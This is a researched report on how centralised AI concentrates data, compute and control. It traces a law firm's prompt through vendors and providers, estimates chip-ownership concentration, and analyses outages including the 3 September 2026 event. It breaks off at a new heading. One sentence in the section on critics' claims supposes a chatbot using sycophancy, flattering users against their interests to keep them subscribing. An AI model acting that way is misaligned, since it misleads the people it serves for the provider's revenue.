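# Centralised AI: testing the claims about concentrated data, compute and control

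## What centralised AI is and what its critics claim

Centralised AI is artificial intelligence that a few organisations train, host and govern, and that everyone else uses over the internet. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. When a user types into a web page or an app, the text is sent to a data centre, where a model computes an answer that is sent back. The user never has a copy of the model. A model is a very large file of weights, which are numbers set during training, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Some model developers (the organisations that train models) keep their weights private, while others publish them as open-weight models that anyone may download and run on their own machine.

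Training and running large models takes compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips. Much of it belongs to hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres. In this report, the term refers to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Critics say that this concentration lets one fault stop many services, exposes private data to theft and leads companies to shape products around profit. To judge these claims, regulators, buyers and users first need to know which companies handle a request and what each can do with it.

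### From the screen to the log

A fictional law firm of 200 people is choosing an AI assistant. While testing one, a junior lawyer uploads the draft contract for a client's unannounced takeover and asks which clauses look risky. The question and the file together make up the prompt, which is whatever a user or program sends to a model.

The prompt goes first to the company that sells the assistant. Its servers receive the text in readable form. The company may keep the exchange so that the lawyer can return to it, and it can refuse the request or close the account. It probably has suppliers of its own, although the lawyer sees only one logo. Google's *Big Sur AI Subprocessors* (2025) names five for a single AI product. Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services host it, OpenAI and Microsoft Azure run the language models, and Datadog measures performance. Each supplier is authorised to do only a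 limited job, so Datadog's presence on the list does not mean that its staff can read contracts.

Some apps send prompts to a model router, a service that forwards each prompt to one of many inference providers. These are companies that run a model on their own or rented machines and answer requests to it. The router OpenRouter stores no prompts by default. If a customer turns on logging, its administrators can view everything their colleagues logged. OpenRouter gives a 1% discount to customers who let it use their prompts to improve its product. It also screens traffic for child sexual abuse material and may hold flagged material for human review, so its software must be able to read the traffic. It can also decline to forward a prompt. OpenRouter warns that each provider has its own policy on storing customers' text and training on it. Companies can also put a monitoring gateway in front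 of a model. According to Cloudflare's *Logging* (2026), each entry in its gateway's log can include the prompt and the response.

Suppose the prompt ends up at OpenAI, which is both a model developer and an inference provider. OpenAI does not train on what business software sends it unless the customer opts in. It keeps logs to detect abuse, by default for up to 30 days and longer where the law requires, and those logs may contain prompts and answers. Approved customers can get zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers after it has served a request. OpenAI still keeps images for manual review if software flags them as possible child abuse material, and it reserves the right, on written notice, to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer.

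One reason to keep logs is that some serious misuse becomes visible only across many interactions, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic appears to have acted on a similar worry. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of retention, while OpenAI was testing a system that would pass its staff only a narrow safety signal.

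Two more companies may have handled the contract by this point. OpenAI uses Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its American and European regional addresses, and Cloudflare (2025) lists Google and Oracle among the suppliers for its developer platform. Another company may own the machines that run the model. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier from 2019 to 2023, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*, and OpenAI has since made deals with Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave and Google. Microsoft alone processes data in 16 countries, according to the supplier list OpenAI published in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). A data centre's owner can cut off the machines, but whether its staff could read a prompt depends on the encryption and the hosting contract.

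By evening, the app vendor's conversation history, a gateway's log and OpenAI's abuse log may each contain a copy of the takeover document, with different administrators and deletion dates.

### Five claims

Critics often use the word "centralised" to make several complaints at once. There are five distinct complaints, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The critics' most basic claim is that a few companies own the compute, the data and the leading models, and newcomers cannot catch up. The argument rests on economies of scale. A developer pays for training once, and each further question costs it little. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit, the compute to train Google's Gemini cost an estimated $191 million. That is $191 per user with a million users but less than $2 with a hundred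 million, so a newcomer with few customers cannot match the price. Large developers can also use their customers' conversations to improve the next model. Help for small rivals may not last, because they become attractive acquisitions for the large firms.

Critics also claim that shared dependence spreads failures. If hospitals, banks and schools all build on one model, that model is a single point of failure, and a fault in it reaches all of them at once. A second supplier helps only if it does not fail for the same reason. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that separately developed models process information in similar ways. That raises the prospect of a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several systems thought to be independent. However, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring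 AI, most application developers keep live backups with other providers, so a failure at one would not take every application down.

Outages are mostly accidents, but the claim about control is that a few companies, or governments with power over them, can choose to withdraw or alter what many people rely on. When a developer retires a popular model, many businesses have to adjust at the same time. The law firm could find that its assistant interprets indemnity clauses differently, even though nobody at the firm has changed a setting. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* goes further and raises the possibility that a few companies or governments could use a widely used model for manipulation or censorship.

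Saif, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review on Understanding the Decentralized and Collaborative Approach*, treat data theft as an inherent danger of gathering data in one place. This combines two claims, that pooled data is easier to steal and that it is more rewarding to steal. A large provider might be much harder to break into than a law firm's own server, but a break-in there could still be worse because it could yield the secrets of thousands of firms. Evidence on data theft also has to distinguish an exposure, which leaves data open to outsiders, from a breach, in which investigators can show that outsiders took or read it.

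Finally, critics hold that revenue pulls products away from users' interests. For example, a chatbot may keep people subscribing through sycophancy, researchers' term for agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Bengio and colleagues describe the general incentive: much of the harm from AI falls on third parties and so never appears in a company's accounts, and a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. This makes the claim plausible, but experiments are needed to establish whether revenue has changed any answer that a user receives.

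### Who makes the case

Some of the keenest critics of centralised AI are building the alternative. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, dates his interest in decentralised AI to the mid-1990s. In 2001 and 2002 he tried to combine worldwide distributed computing with strong encryption, and concluded that the technology was not ready. He now runs SingularityNET, which is developing a network on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly without a central operator. In *The crusade against the oligopolies*, he describes the aim as a network that nobody owns or controls. He acknowledges his own stake in the outcome in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, where he expects the early builders to hold a privileged position for a while and to profit from it. In the same essay he concedes that decentralisation "doesn't, in itself, fully solve anything", and discusses at length how to stop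 someone from copying part of an open network and removing the good intentions built into it.

Academic critics point out that hospitals and laboratories hold valuable records they will not hand to a central company. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, by Singh, Lu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, proposes that these institutions collaborate without one. Its case against centralised AI cites breaches of health data, governance troubles at OpenAI and Google, lawsuits over training data, and platforms that lock their customers in. These examples, offered in support of a research programme, show that such problems occur, but not how often or whether they would be less common under another design.

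Economists and financial supervisors have different concerns about centralised AI. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), a paper in favour of combining many specialised models, cites INET Economics's explanation that the market concentrates because the fixed costs of training keep growing, good training data is getting scarcer, and firms compete hard for talent. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Policy Committee has identified reliance on a few model and infrastructure suppliers as a possible source of systemic risk. The argument is that even if each bank chooses its supplier sensibly, the sector as a whole may end up resembling a monoculture without any single bank being able to see it.

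The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. The report judged concentration to be high and found no established method for predicting how a failure would spread. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and replaced the section with a shorter passage on widespread reliance on a few models. They still consider this reliance a concern, and write that wider adoption has since multiplied the potential points of failure.

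*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. Experts judged severity only for risks they knew about, by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

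One of the 24 was power centralisation, defined as AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups and unfair distribution of the benefits. It scored 3.47 out of 5, just below the three risks that tied for the top at 3.49. On average, the experts gave it an 18.0% chance of catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8), or about 11% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. When all participants picked their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

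The outcomes counted as catastrophic in the 18% figure included a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion and authoritarian lock-in. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues caution that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The category is also broader than any of the five claims. It is relevant to ownership and control, but hardly at all to whether one provider's outage spreads or whether a law firm's contracts would be safer elsewhere.

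### Compared with what?

Defenders of large providers answer that their size lets them spend more on security and makes oversight easier. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes layered controls across devices, networks and applications, and heavy investment in security research. Although this is the company's own account, few law firms could truthfully claim similar controls and investment.

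Critics of centralised AI concede that it makes some kinds of oversight easier. Singh and colleagues accept that malicious participants are harder to deal with when no central authority is watching. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, observes that any verified pause in AI development would depend on large computing sites that inspectors can monitor, and he hopes to make such sites unnecessary. Experts in the Delphi study put most of the responsibility for prevention on governments and the developers of general-purpose models, and some argued that it is best to intervene upstream, with the few firms that make the design choices. Once people have downloaded open weights, nobody can recall every copy, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can repair a flaw for all its users.

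A fault in centralised AI counts against centralisation only if a realistic alternative has less of it. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "marginal risk" for this kind of comparison, meaning the additional risk compared with a relevant baseline. The report applies the idea to open-weight models, but it applies equally well to centralised AI.

The law firm could compare centralised AI with several alternatives. It could run an open-weight model on a server in its own office. No outside company would then receive the takeover contract, but the firm's small IT team would have to defend the server, and a flaw in a popular open-weight model would still affect everyone who had downloaded it. A router would give the firm substitutes if a provider failed, but it would also add another company able to read the firm's prompts. If the firm did without AI, the contract would still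 be in its email and document storage, quite possibly in a hyperscaler's data centre.

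## Measuring who owns the compute, the data and the models

To measure how centralised AI is, a regulator has to choose what to count. The critics' claim about ownership covers chips, cloud computing, models, users and stored conversations, and a company can dominate one of these layers while barely appearing in another. The regulator also needs a unit, because a company's share of cloud computing may differ when measured in dollars, chips or megawatts. Calculating each share is then simple, but it is harder to tell whether the share gives power to the company that owns the machines, the one that rents them or the developer whose model runs on them.

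A market-share figure can mislead if it measures the wrong market. *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment*, from the European think tank cep, puts Nvidia's share of the AI GPU market at up to 92%. GPUs, or graphics processing units, do most of the world's AI computing, and Nvidia is their leading designer. But the footnote leads to an article about add-in graphics cards, which people mostly buy for desktop computers. The 92% is therefore a share of the add-in card market, although Nvidia does dominate AI chips too.

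### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the combined share of the largest few firms, but it does not show how that share is divided. A five-firm share of 70% could mean five similar rivals or one very large firm and four small ones. Economists therefore also use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share, which gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667.

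American competition agencies use the index to screen mergers. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. From 1982 until 2010, the agencies called markets between 1,000 and 1,800 "moderately concentrated", a label that is still useful. A high score is a reason to examine a merger more closely, and companies can rebut the presumption that the merger would do harm.

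### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip with Nvidia's H100 by the number of basic calculations it can do per second at its peak. One of Google's recent chips is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, which matter more than peak speed for some jobs.

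Companies rarely disclose how many chips they own, so Epoch estimates the number from sales. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the hyperscalers, then checks the result against what the companies spend on buildings and equipment. It counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as belonging to those companies.

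Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's compute figures for each hyperscaler. The index can be calculated from these figures and Epoch's estimates for CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, and xAI, a model developer. The world total is about 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (millions) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
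| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.25% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.75% | 8 |
| Total of these seven | 15.65 | 78.25% | 1,265 |

The other 22% belongs to owners that Epoch does not list individually. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so none of them should have more than 4.25%, and together they can add at most about 90 points to the index. The index is therefore between roughly 1,265 and 1,355, which is moderately concentrated. Even if a single company owned the whole remainder, the index would be about 1,740, still below the official threshold for high concentration. However, a merger of Google and Amazon would add 625 points and push the index above that threshold.

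These figures are estimates, and Epoch has already revised them. It earlier put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. The revision raised the latest figure by about four percentage points, half as much as the rise in the share that Epoch now reports. Both versions show the share rising, so the upward trend seems more reliable than the exact share.

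Epoch's count leaves out the custom chips that Meta and Microsoft make, which are far less numerous than Google's or Amazon's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world total, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. Including the upper figure would more than double the Chinese share. It would make little difference to the hyperscalers' share, because Epoch assumes that the smuggled chips came from other buyers.

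Network World also cites Synergy Research Group's finding that hyperscale operators account for 48% of all data-centre capacity. That figure and the 71% figure may both be right, because the unit differs here too.

### Landlords and tenants

When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI's ownership data lists those chips under the cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the table because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, their cloud partners own virtually all of the compute they use.

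Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer uses. In December 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab just under 1 million and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, 0.62 million. The ranges are wide, so OpenAI may not have used more compute than DeepMind. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, partly because Epoch AI can only estimate how much of Google's fleet goes to cloud customers and other internal uses.

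Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. That gives the five a 38% share, which adds only about 325 points to the index. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five used half. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

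Ownership of compute is therefore more concentrated than its use by AI developers. Which of the two matters depends on whether developers need the owners more than the owners need them. Demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- or fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026. These conditions favour the owners, and a start-up that loses its cloud contract may struggle to find another it can afford.

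The largest tenants are in a much stronger position. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and in 2026 it took over xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, along with part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. OpenAI is Oracle's biggest cloud customer, and Oracle would have trouble replacing it. Cloud companies also often invest in their tenants, as Jackson and Hogg (2025) describe in *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background paper for the OECD. Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic in November 2024, when Anthropic named Amazon's cloud as its primary training partner. It is hard to say which side has more bargaining power in a deal like that, and a chart of chip ownership doesn't show it.

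A small difference in growth rates could quickly concentrate the use of compute as well as its ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of running AI compute at the end of 2025. In a projection that Epoch itself calls naïve, the two start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

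### Chip factories and clouds

The most extreme concentration is in the supply chain behind the data centres. Jackson and Hogg list three segments in which one company reportedly has more than 80% of the world market. ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs the GPUs. A market in which one firm has an 80% share scores at least 6,400 on the index.

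For GPUs, that verdict depends on a narrow definition of the market. Google's own chips, which are not GPUs, add up to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute. If they and the chips of Amazon, AMD and Huawei count as substitutes, Nvidia's share of all AI compute must be below 80%. The verdict also depends on the region. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold 55% of the AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, and local makers nearly 41%.

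Concentration in chip manufacturing is much harder to dispute. TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators use its technology, so a company that designs its own chips to avoid relying on Nvidia still depends on TSMC.

Cloud computing is a less clear case. Jackson and Hogg report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than 60% of the global market, while OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026, cites 74% for 2023. If three companies share 60% equally, they contribute 1,200 points, and any unequal split contributes more. At 74%, the minimum is 1,825. The 74% estimate therefore puts cloud computing above the official threshold however the three companies divide their share, but with the lower estimate it could fall on either side. Both figures cover cloud services in general, including ordinary websites and databases.

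Jackson and Hogg did not do the formal analysis that competition authorities use to define a market, and they warn that these shares may not correspond to economic markets. They also point out that a high share may be a reward for innovation. ASML has more than 80% because no other firm has managed to sell a comparable machine.

### Why so few companies

The fixed cost of training favours developers with many customers. The cost of the final training run also understates the cost of entering the market. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training, and the rest to answer users. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A newcomer would also need to pay for experiments, including failed ones like those its rivals learned from.

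Chip shortages add to the advantage of large companies, and new chip factories take years to build. Hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies do. They also spent $156 billion on buildings and equipment in the first quarter of 2026 alone, a scale that few others can match. Nvidia does not want to depend on a handful of powerful buyers. It invests in smaller cloud companies and has agreed to buy, until 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell.

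Established companies can also distribute AI through products people already use. Google can put AI answers in its search results without persuading anyone to open a new account. A law firm that already buys email and word processing from Microsoft could find it easier to switch on Microsoft's assistant than to negotiate with a new supplier, even if the new supplier's model reads contracts better. The OECD lists bundling and default settings among the main risks to competition in AI applications.

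The last common explanation is a data feedback loop, in which developers use conversations with users to improve a model, the better model attracts more users, and their conversations help improve the next model. If the loop is strong, an early lead in users could become permanent.

### Testing the feedback loop

The OECD brief names data feedback as a risk for both data and models, citing Korinek and Vipra (2025) among others, but does not measure the effect. A developer could measure it directly by training two otherwise identical models, one with its users' conversations and one without, and asking people to compare their answers blind. It could then repeat the test with ten times as many conversations to see whether the benefit levels off. Outsiders cannot run this test because they lack the conversations, but a regulator could ask a developer for the results of any such comparison.

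Until then, the best available test is to look for the loop's consequences. A strong loop should keep newcomers, who start with no users, from catching up with the leading developers. The OECD tracks which models offer the best performance available at their price, a group it calls the AI Economic Frontier. Over three years, the number of developers with a model in that group rose from two to eight, including specialised newcomers from the United States and China. Models typically stayed in the group for only a few months. Anthropic's annualised revenue also grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, despite OpenAI's very large user base.

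This is fairly good evidence against a loop strong enough to lock in the leader by itself, but it cannot rule out a weaker one. A newcomer might catch up by training on the answers of a leader's model, which would give it some of the benefit of the leader's data. The loop may also be stronger in some kinds of work. Anthropic's growth came largely from demand for coding and other multi-step tasks, where a log can record whether a program ran. That is a much clearer signal than a user's silence after a chat. Some data never enters the loop, such as prompts from OpenAI's business customers who have not opted in.

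### Newcomers, prices and open weights

The critics' claim looks weakest for models. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. But these counts don't measure market share. A market split equally among 47 developers would score 213 on the index, while one in which a single developer had 80% of the customers would score more than 6,400. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, and nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China.

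The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Competition does not explain the whole drop. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which by itself would cut costs by around 45% over the same 27 months, and better algorithms lower them further. A monopolist whose costs were falling that fast might cut its prices too. Customers' total bills may still rise, since AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, generate far more text per task than chatbots.

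Open-weight models provide stronger evidence that a lead in models is hard to keep. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months on Epoch's index of capabilities. The average gap was about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, so open models are not steadily catching up. But a buyer willing to wait four months can choose among many inference providers or run the model itself, and a developer that raises its prices has to compete with models that are nearly as good and free to download.

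Open weights do much less to spread control of the chips, because someone still has to run the model, often on Nvidia hardware in a hyperscaler's data centre. A critic who looks at chip manufacturing and a defender who looks at models can therefore reach opposite conclusions from sound evidence. A buyer should care most about the layer it would find hardest to replace. The law firm will depend on TSMC whatever it chooses, though it can change its model within weeks if its software allows it.

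### Users and their conversations

OpenAI serves around one billion people, according to Epoch, but that figure does not give its market share. Someone may use ChatGPT at home and Copilot at work, and see Google's AI summaries without choosing to, and so count as a user of all three companies' products. Shares based on such counts can add up to more than 100%, which makes the concentration index meaningless. Counting website visits avoids some of the overlap but leaves out phone apps and models built into other software. The OECD says that data on market shares is difficult to obtain even for model developers, so a reader needs to know the unit, the month and the country before using a figure for a chatbot's "market share".

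For privacy, the most important quantity is how many conversations each company stores. Epoch's estimates cover chips, not conversations, and the OECD brief warns about concentrated data but gives no figures for any company's holdings.

User numbers are a poor substitute for counts of stored conversations, because companies keep conversations for different lengths of time. If a chatbot has 500 million users who each have one conversation a day, and the company deletes every conversation after 30 days, it holds 15 billion at any moment. A rival with 100 million equally active users that has deleted nothing for two years holds 73 billion, so it could lose almost five times as many.

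Chip ownership is also a poor guide to who holds the data, since the owner of the machines may be unable to read the conversations on them. To measure this directly, a regulator could require each company that handles prompts to report how many conversations it stores, how old the oldest are, how many people could be identified from them and which suppliers hold readable copies.

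## Tracing shared dependencies and counting outages

To find out what would stop working if a company failed for an afternoon, a buyer can trace one task at a time. The company's share of the world's chips does not show this. For each task, the buyer lists every service it needs, marks those that the main system and its backup share, and looks up how often each has failed. Finally, the buyer switches off the main system and checks whether people can still do the work.

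Suppose the law firm reviews contracts with an assistant built on an OpenAI model, and pays for a second one, built on Anthropic's Claude, as a backup. Its list might look like this:

| What the task needs | Main assistant | Backup | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | The firm's Microsoft accounts | The firm's Microsoft accounts | Yes |
| The contracts | The firm's online document storage | The firm's online document storage | Yes |
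| Network protection in front of the app | Cloudflare | The vendor has not said | Unknown |
| Model | OpenAI | Anthropic | No |
| Data centres | Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others | Possibly |

The models come from rival companies, but a fault in the firm's Microsoft accounts would lock its lawyers out of both assistants. The data centres are harder to judge, because two developers can rent from the same cloud company in different regions. Nvidia and TSMC would appear in both columns too, but they matter less here because if TSMC's factories stopped, new chips would become scarce but those already installed would keep working.

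On a real list, many entries would be unknown. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank, says that organisations buying an AI product have little or no view of the models and hosting services beneath it. It suggests learning from the software bill of materials, an inventory of every component in a program. Without a similar inventory for AI products, the firm has to ask each vendor which other companies' failures would stop its product from working. On 3 September 2026, the coding tool Cursor had errors for over two hours because of a fault at Anthropic, according to Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026). A team that used Claude models in Cursor and kept Claude's own app as a backup would have had trouble with both.

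### How much a backup is worth

A provider that is available 99.5% of the time is down for 0.5% of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 44 hours. If a second provider is equally reliable and the two fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, or about 13 minutes.

The 13 minutes depends entirely on independence. Engineers often correct for shared causes with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each system's failures comes from something that disables both. If each provider is unavailable for a fraction u of the time, then

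joint downtime = βu + ((1 − β)u)².

The first term covers common-cause failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap. If a tenth of failures share a cause, the first term is 4.4 hours a year and the second is 11 minutes, so both providers are down together for about 4.6 hours. That is 21 times as long as if all failures were independent, but still far less than the 44 hours for a single provider. Adding a third provider exposed to the same causes would reduce the total by at most 11 minutes. In this example, shared causes produce more joint downtime than coincidence does once they account for more than about one failure in 200.

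If both providers failed only during the busiest third of the day, even unrelated failures would overlap for 39 minutes a year instead of 13.

A second model also doesn't protect the firm from outages in services that both assistants need. If the firm's sign-in system and document storage are each available 99.9% of the time, together they will stop work for about 17 hours a year. The firm might therefore gain more from keeping copies of urgent contracts somewhere else than from paying for a third model.

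### What outage records measure

The 99.5% is realistic. In early September 2026, Anthropic reported that availability over the previous 90 days for its API, which other companies' software connects to, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. OpenAI reported 99.94% for its APIs. Each company's chatbot did worse than its API, with 99.64% for ChatGPT, or about 8 hours of downtime in 90 days, and 99.4% for Claude's website, or about 13 hours. These are averages over all models and types of customer, so a firm that relies on one model could have much more downtime. The providers also maintain their own status pages, and often post a notice after users have noticed the problem.

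User complaints are another way to count outages. Ookla, the company behind the complaint site Downdetector, analysed 3.72 million American reports about six AI and cloud services from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It counted a high-disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives the results for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. The four had 6 such days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

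These figures may partly reflect Claude's growth in users, so they don't establish that its reliability fell eightfold or that it was about twenty times worse than ChatGPT. Claude received almost no complaints until mid-July 2025, so roughly 195 of the 471 days used to calculate its median were close to zero. This puts its median day among the quietest of the days that followed. As Claude gained users, an ordinary day in 2026 could come much closer to ten times that median without any change in the service. ChatGPT had a large audience from the start, so it needed an enormous spike to reach ten times its median. It had four of the five largest days in the data, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025.

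The number of complaints also depends on how many people use a service and what annoys them. NoCode.tech's *User-reported AI disruptions surged 85% in a year* points out that a rush of users hitting their usage limits can look the same as an outage. On 3 September 2026, complaints about ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000 and those about Claude at about 1,400, although Claude's main incident lasted longer.

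Other records also suggest that Claude was down more than ChatGPT, but by a much smaller margin. In January 2026, Anthropic's status page listed about 89 hours of incidents and OpenAI's about 45, according to IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026). The September availability figures give a similar ratio. Even these comparisons are uncertain, because the companies may have different standards for announcing an incident. Google's Gemini had no official incidents in January, which may reflect Google's threshold for announcing them as much as Gemini's reliability.

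The law firm could avoid most of these problems by measuring availability itself. A small program could send each assistant a harmless test question every minute and check the answer. A service with 99.5% availability would fail about 216 of the 43,200 tests in a 30-day month. After a few months the firm would also know how often both assistants failed in the same minute, which is the figure it needs for β.

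### The outages of 3 September 2026

For 34 minutes on the afternoon of 3 September, European time, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok were all failing for some users. This timeline comes from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), together with Notebookcheck.

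| Service | Errors began (UTC) | Recovery (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 13:30 | 17:05 | An outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | First fix at 15:17, incident closed at 16:55 | A routing error |

Some users of Google's Gemini complained as well, but Google did not report an incident.

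A shared cause is most plausible for Claude and Grok. The two services failed within minutes of each other, Anthropic rents all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, and SpaceXAI apologised to its affected "compute partners". However, Anthropic did not name a supplier, although it had attributed a different fault to an upstream cloud provider six days earlier. One Claude model also had a separate incident at 12:37, almost an hour before Grok's problems began.

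ChatGPT is harder to connect to the other two. Some people on X suggested that users locked out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. A surge could expose a routing fault, but OpenAI did not mention one in its explanation. Others blamed Microsoft Azure or Cloudflare. Notebookcheck found no matching incident in Azure's public history, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally. None of the three AI companies has published a shared cause.

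A regulator should not infer a common cause just because outages happen at the same time. In January 2026, Anthropic had 89 hours of incidents and OpenAI had 45, enough to overlap for about five hours by chance alone. Most of those incidents were minor, however, so three prominent chatbots failing together was still unusual.

### Failures with known causes

Amazon and Cloudflare published detailed explanations of their large outages in autumn 2025. On 20 October, two automated processes in Amazon's Virginia region interfered with each other and erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. Programs that needed DynamoDB could no longer connect to it, and the fault spread to businesses that had never chosen to use it. The outage also took down the AI search service Perplexity.

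Cloudflare's failure on 18 November began with a change to the permissions on a database. The change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's servers use to recognise bots, and the file exceeded a limit in the software that read it. The software crashed across Cloudflare's network. Many users could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, although both models were working. A firm that held one subscription as a backup for the other would have lost access to both, because users reached both services through Cloudflare.

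An outage at OpenAI on 23 July 2026 shows how a fault can also disable a backup within the same cloud. OpenAI (2026) traced it to an infrastructure provider whose maintenance system extended routine work to the wrong network devices and removed the routes into and out of a region. OpenAI did not name the provider, but it was probably Microsoft, because Azure's history includes a report of the same date about its West US region. Service began to recover after three and a half hours. Then the provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic, switched on across additional regions and discarded legitimate requests. A customer that had moved its work to another region of the same cloud might have been affected by this second failure. OpenAI's services took almost seven hours to recover fully.

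Some shared dependencies are inside a single company. OpenAI traced one outage to a configuration update that stopped an internal service from retrieving user data. People could not sign in properly to ChatGPT, Codex or the API, so a customer that used the API as a backup for ChatGPT would have lost both.

### Testing the fallback

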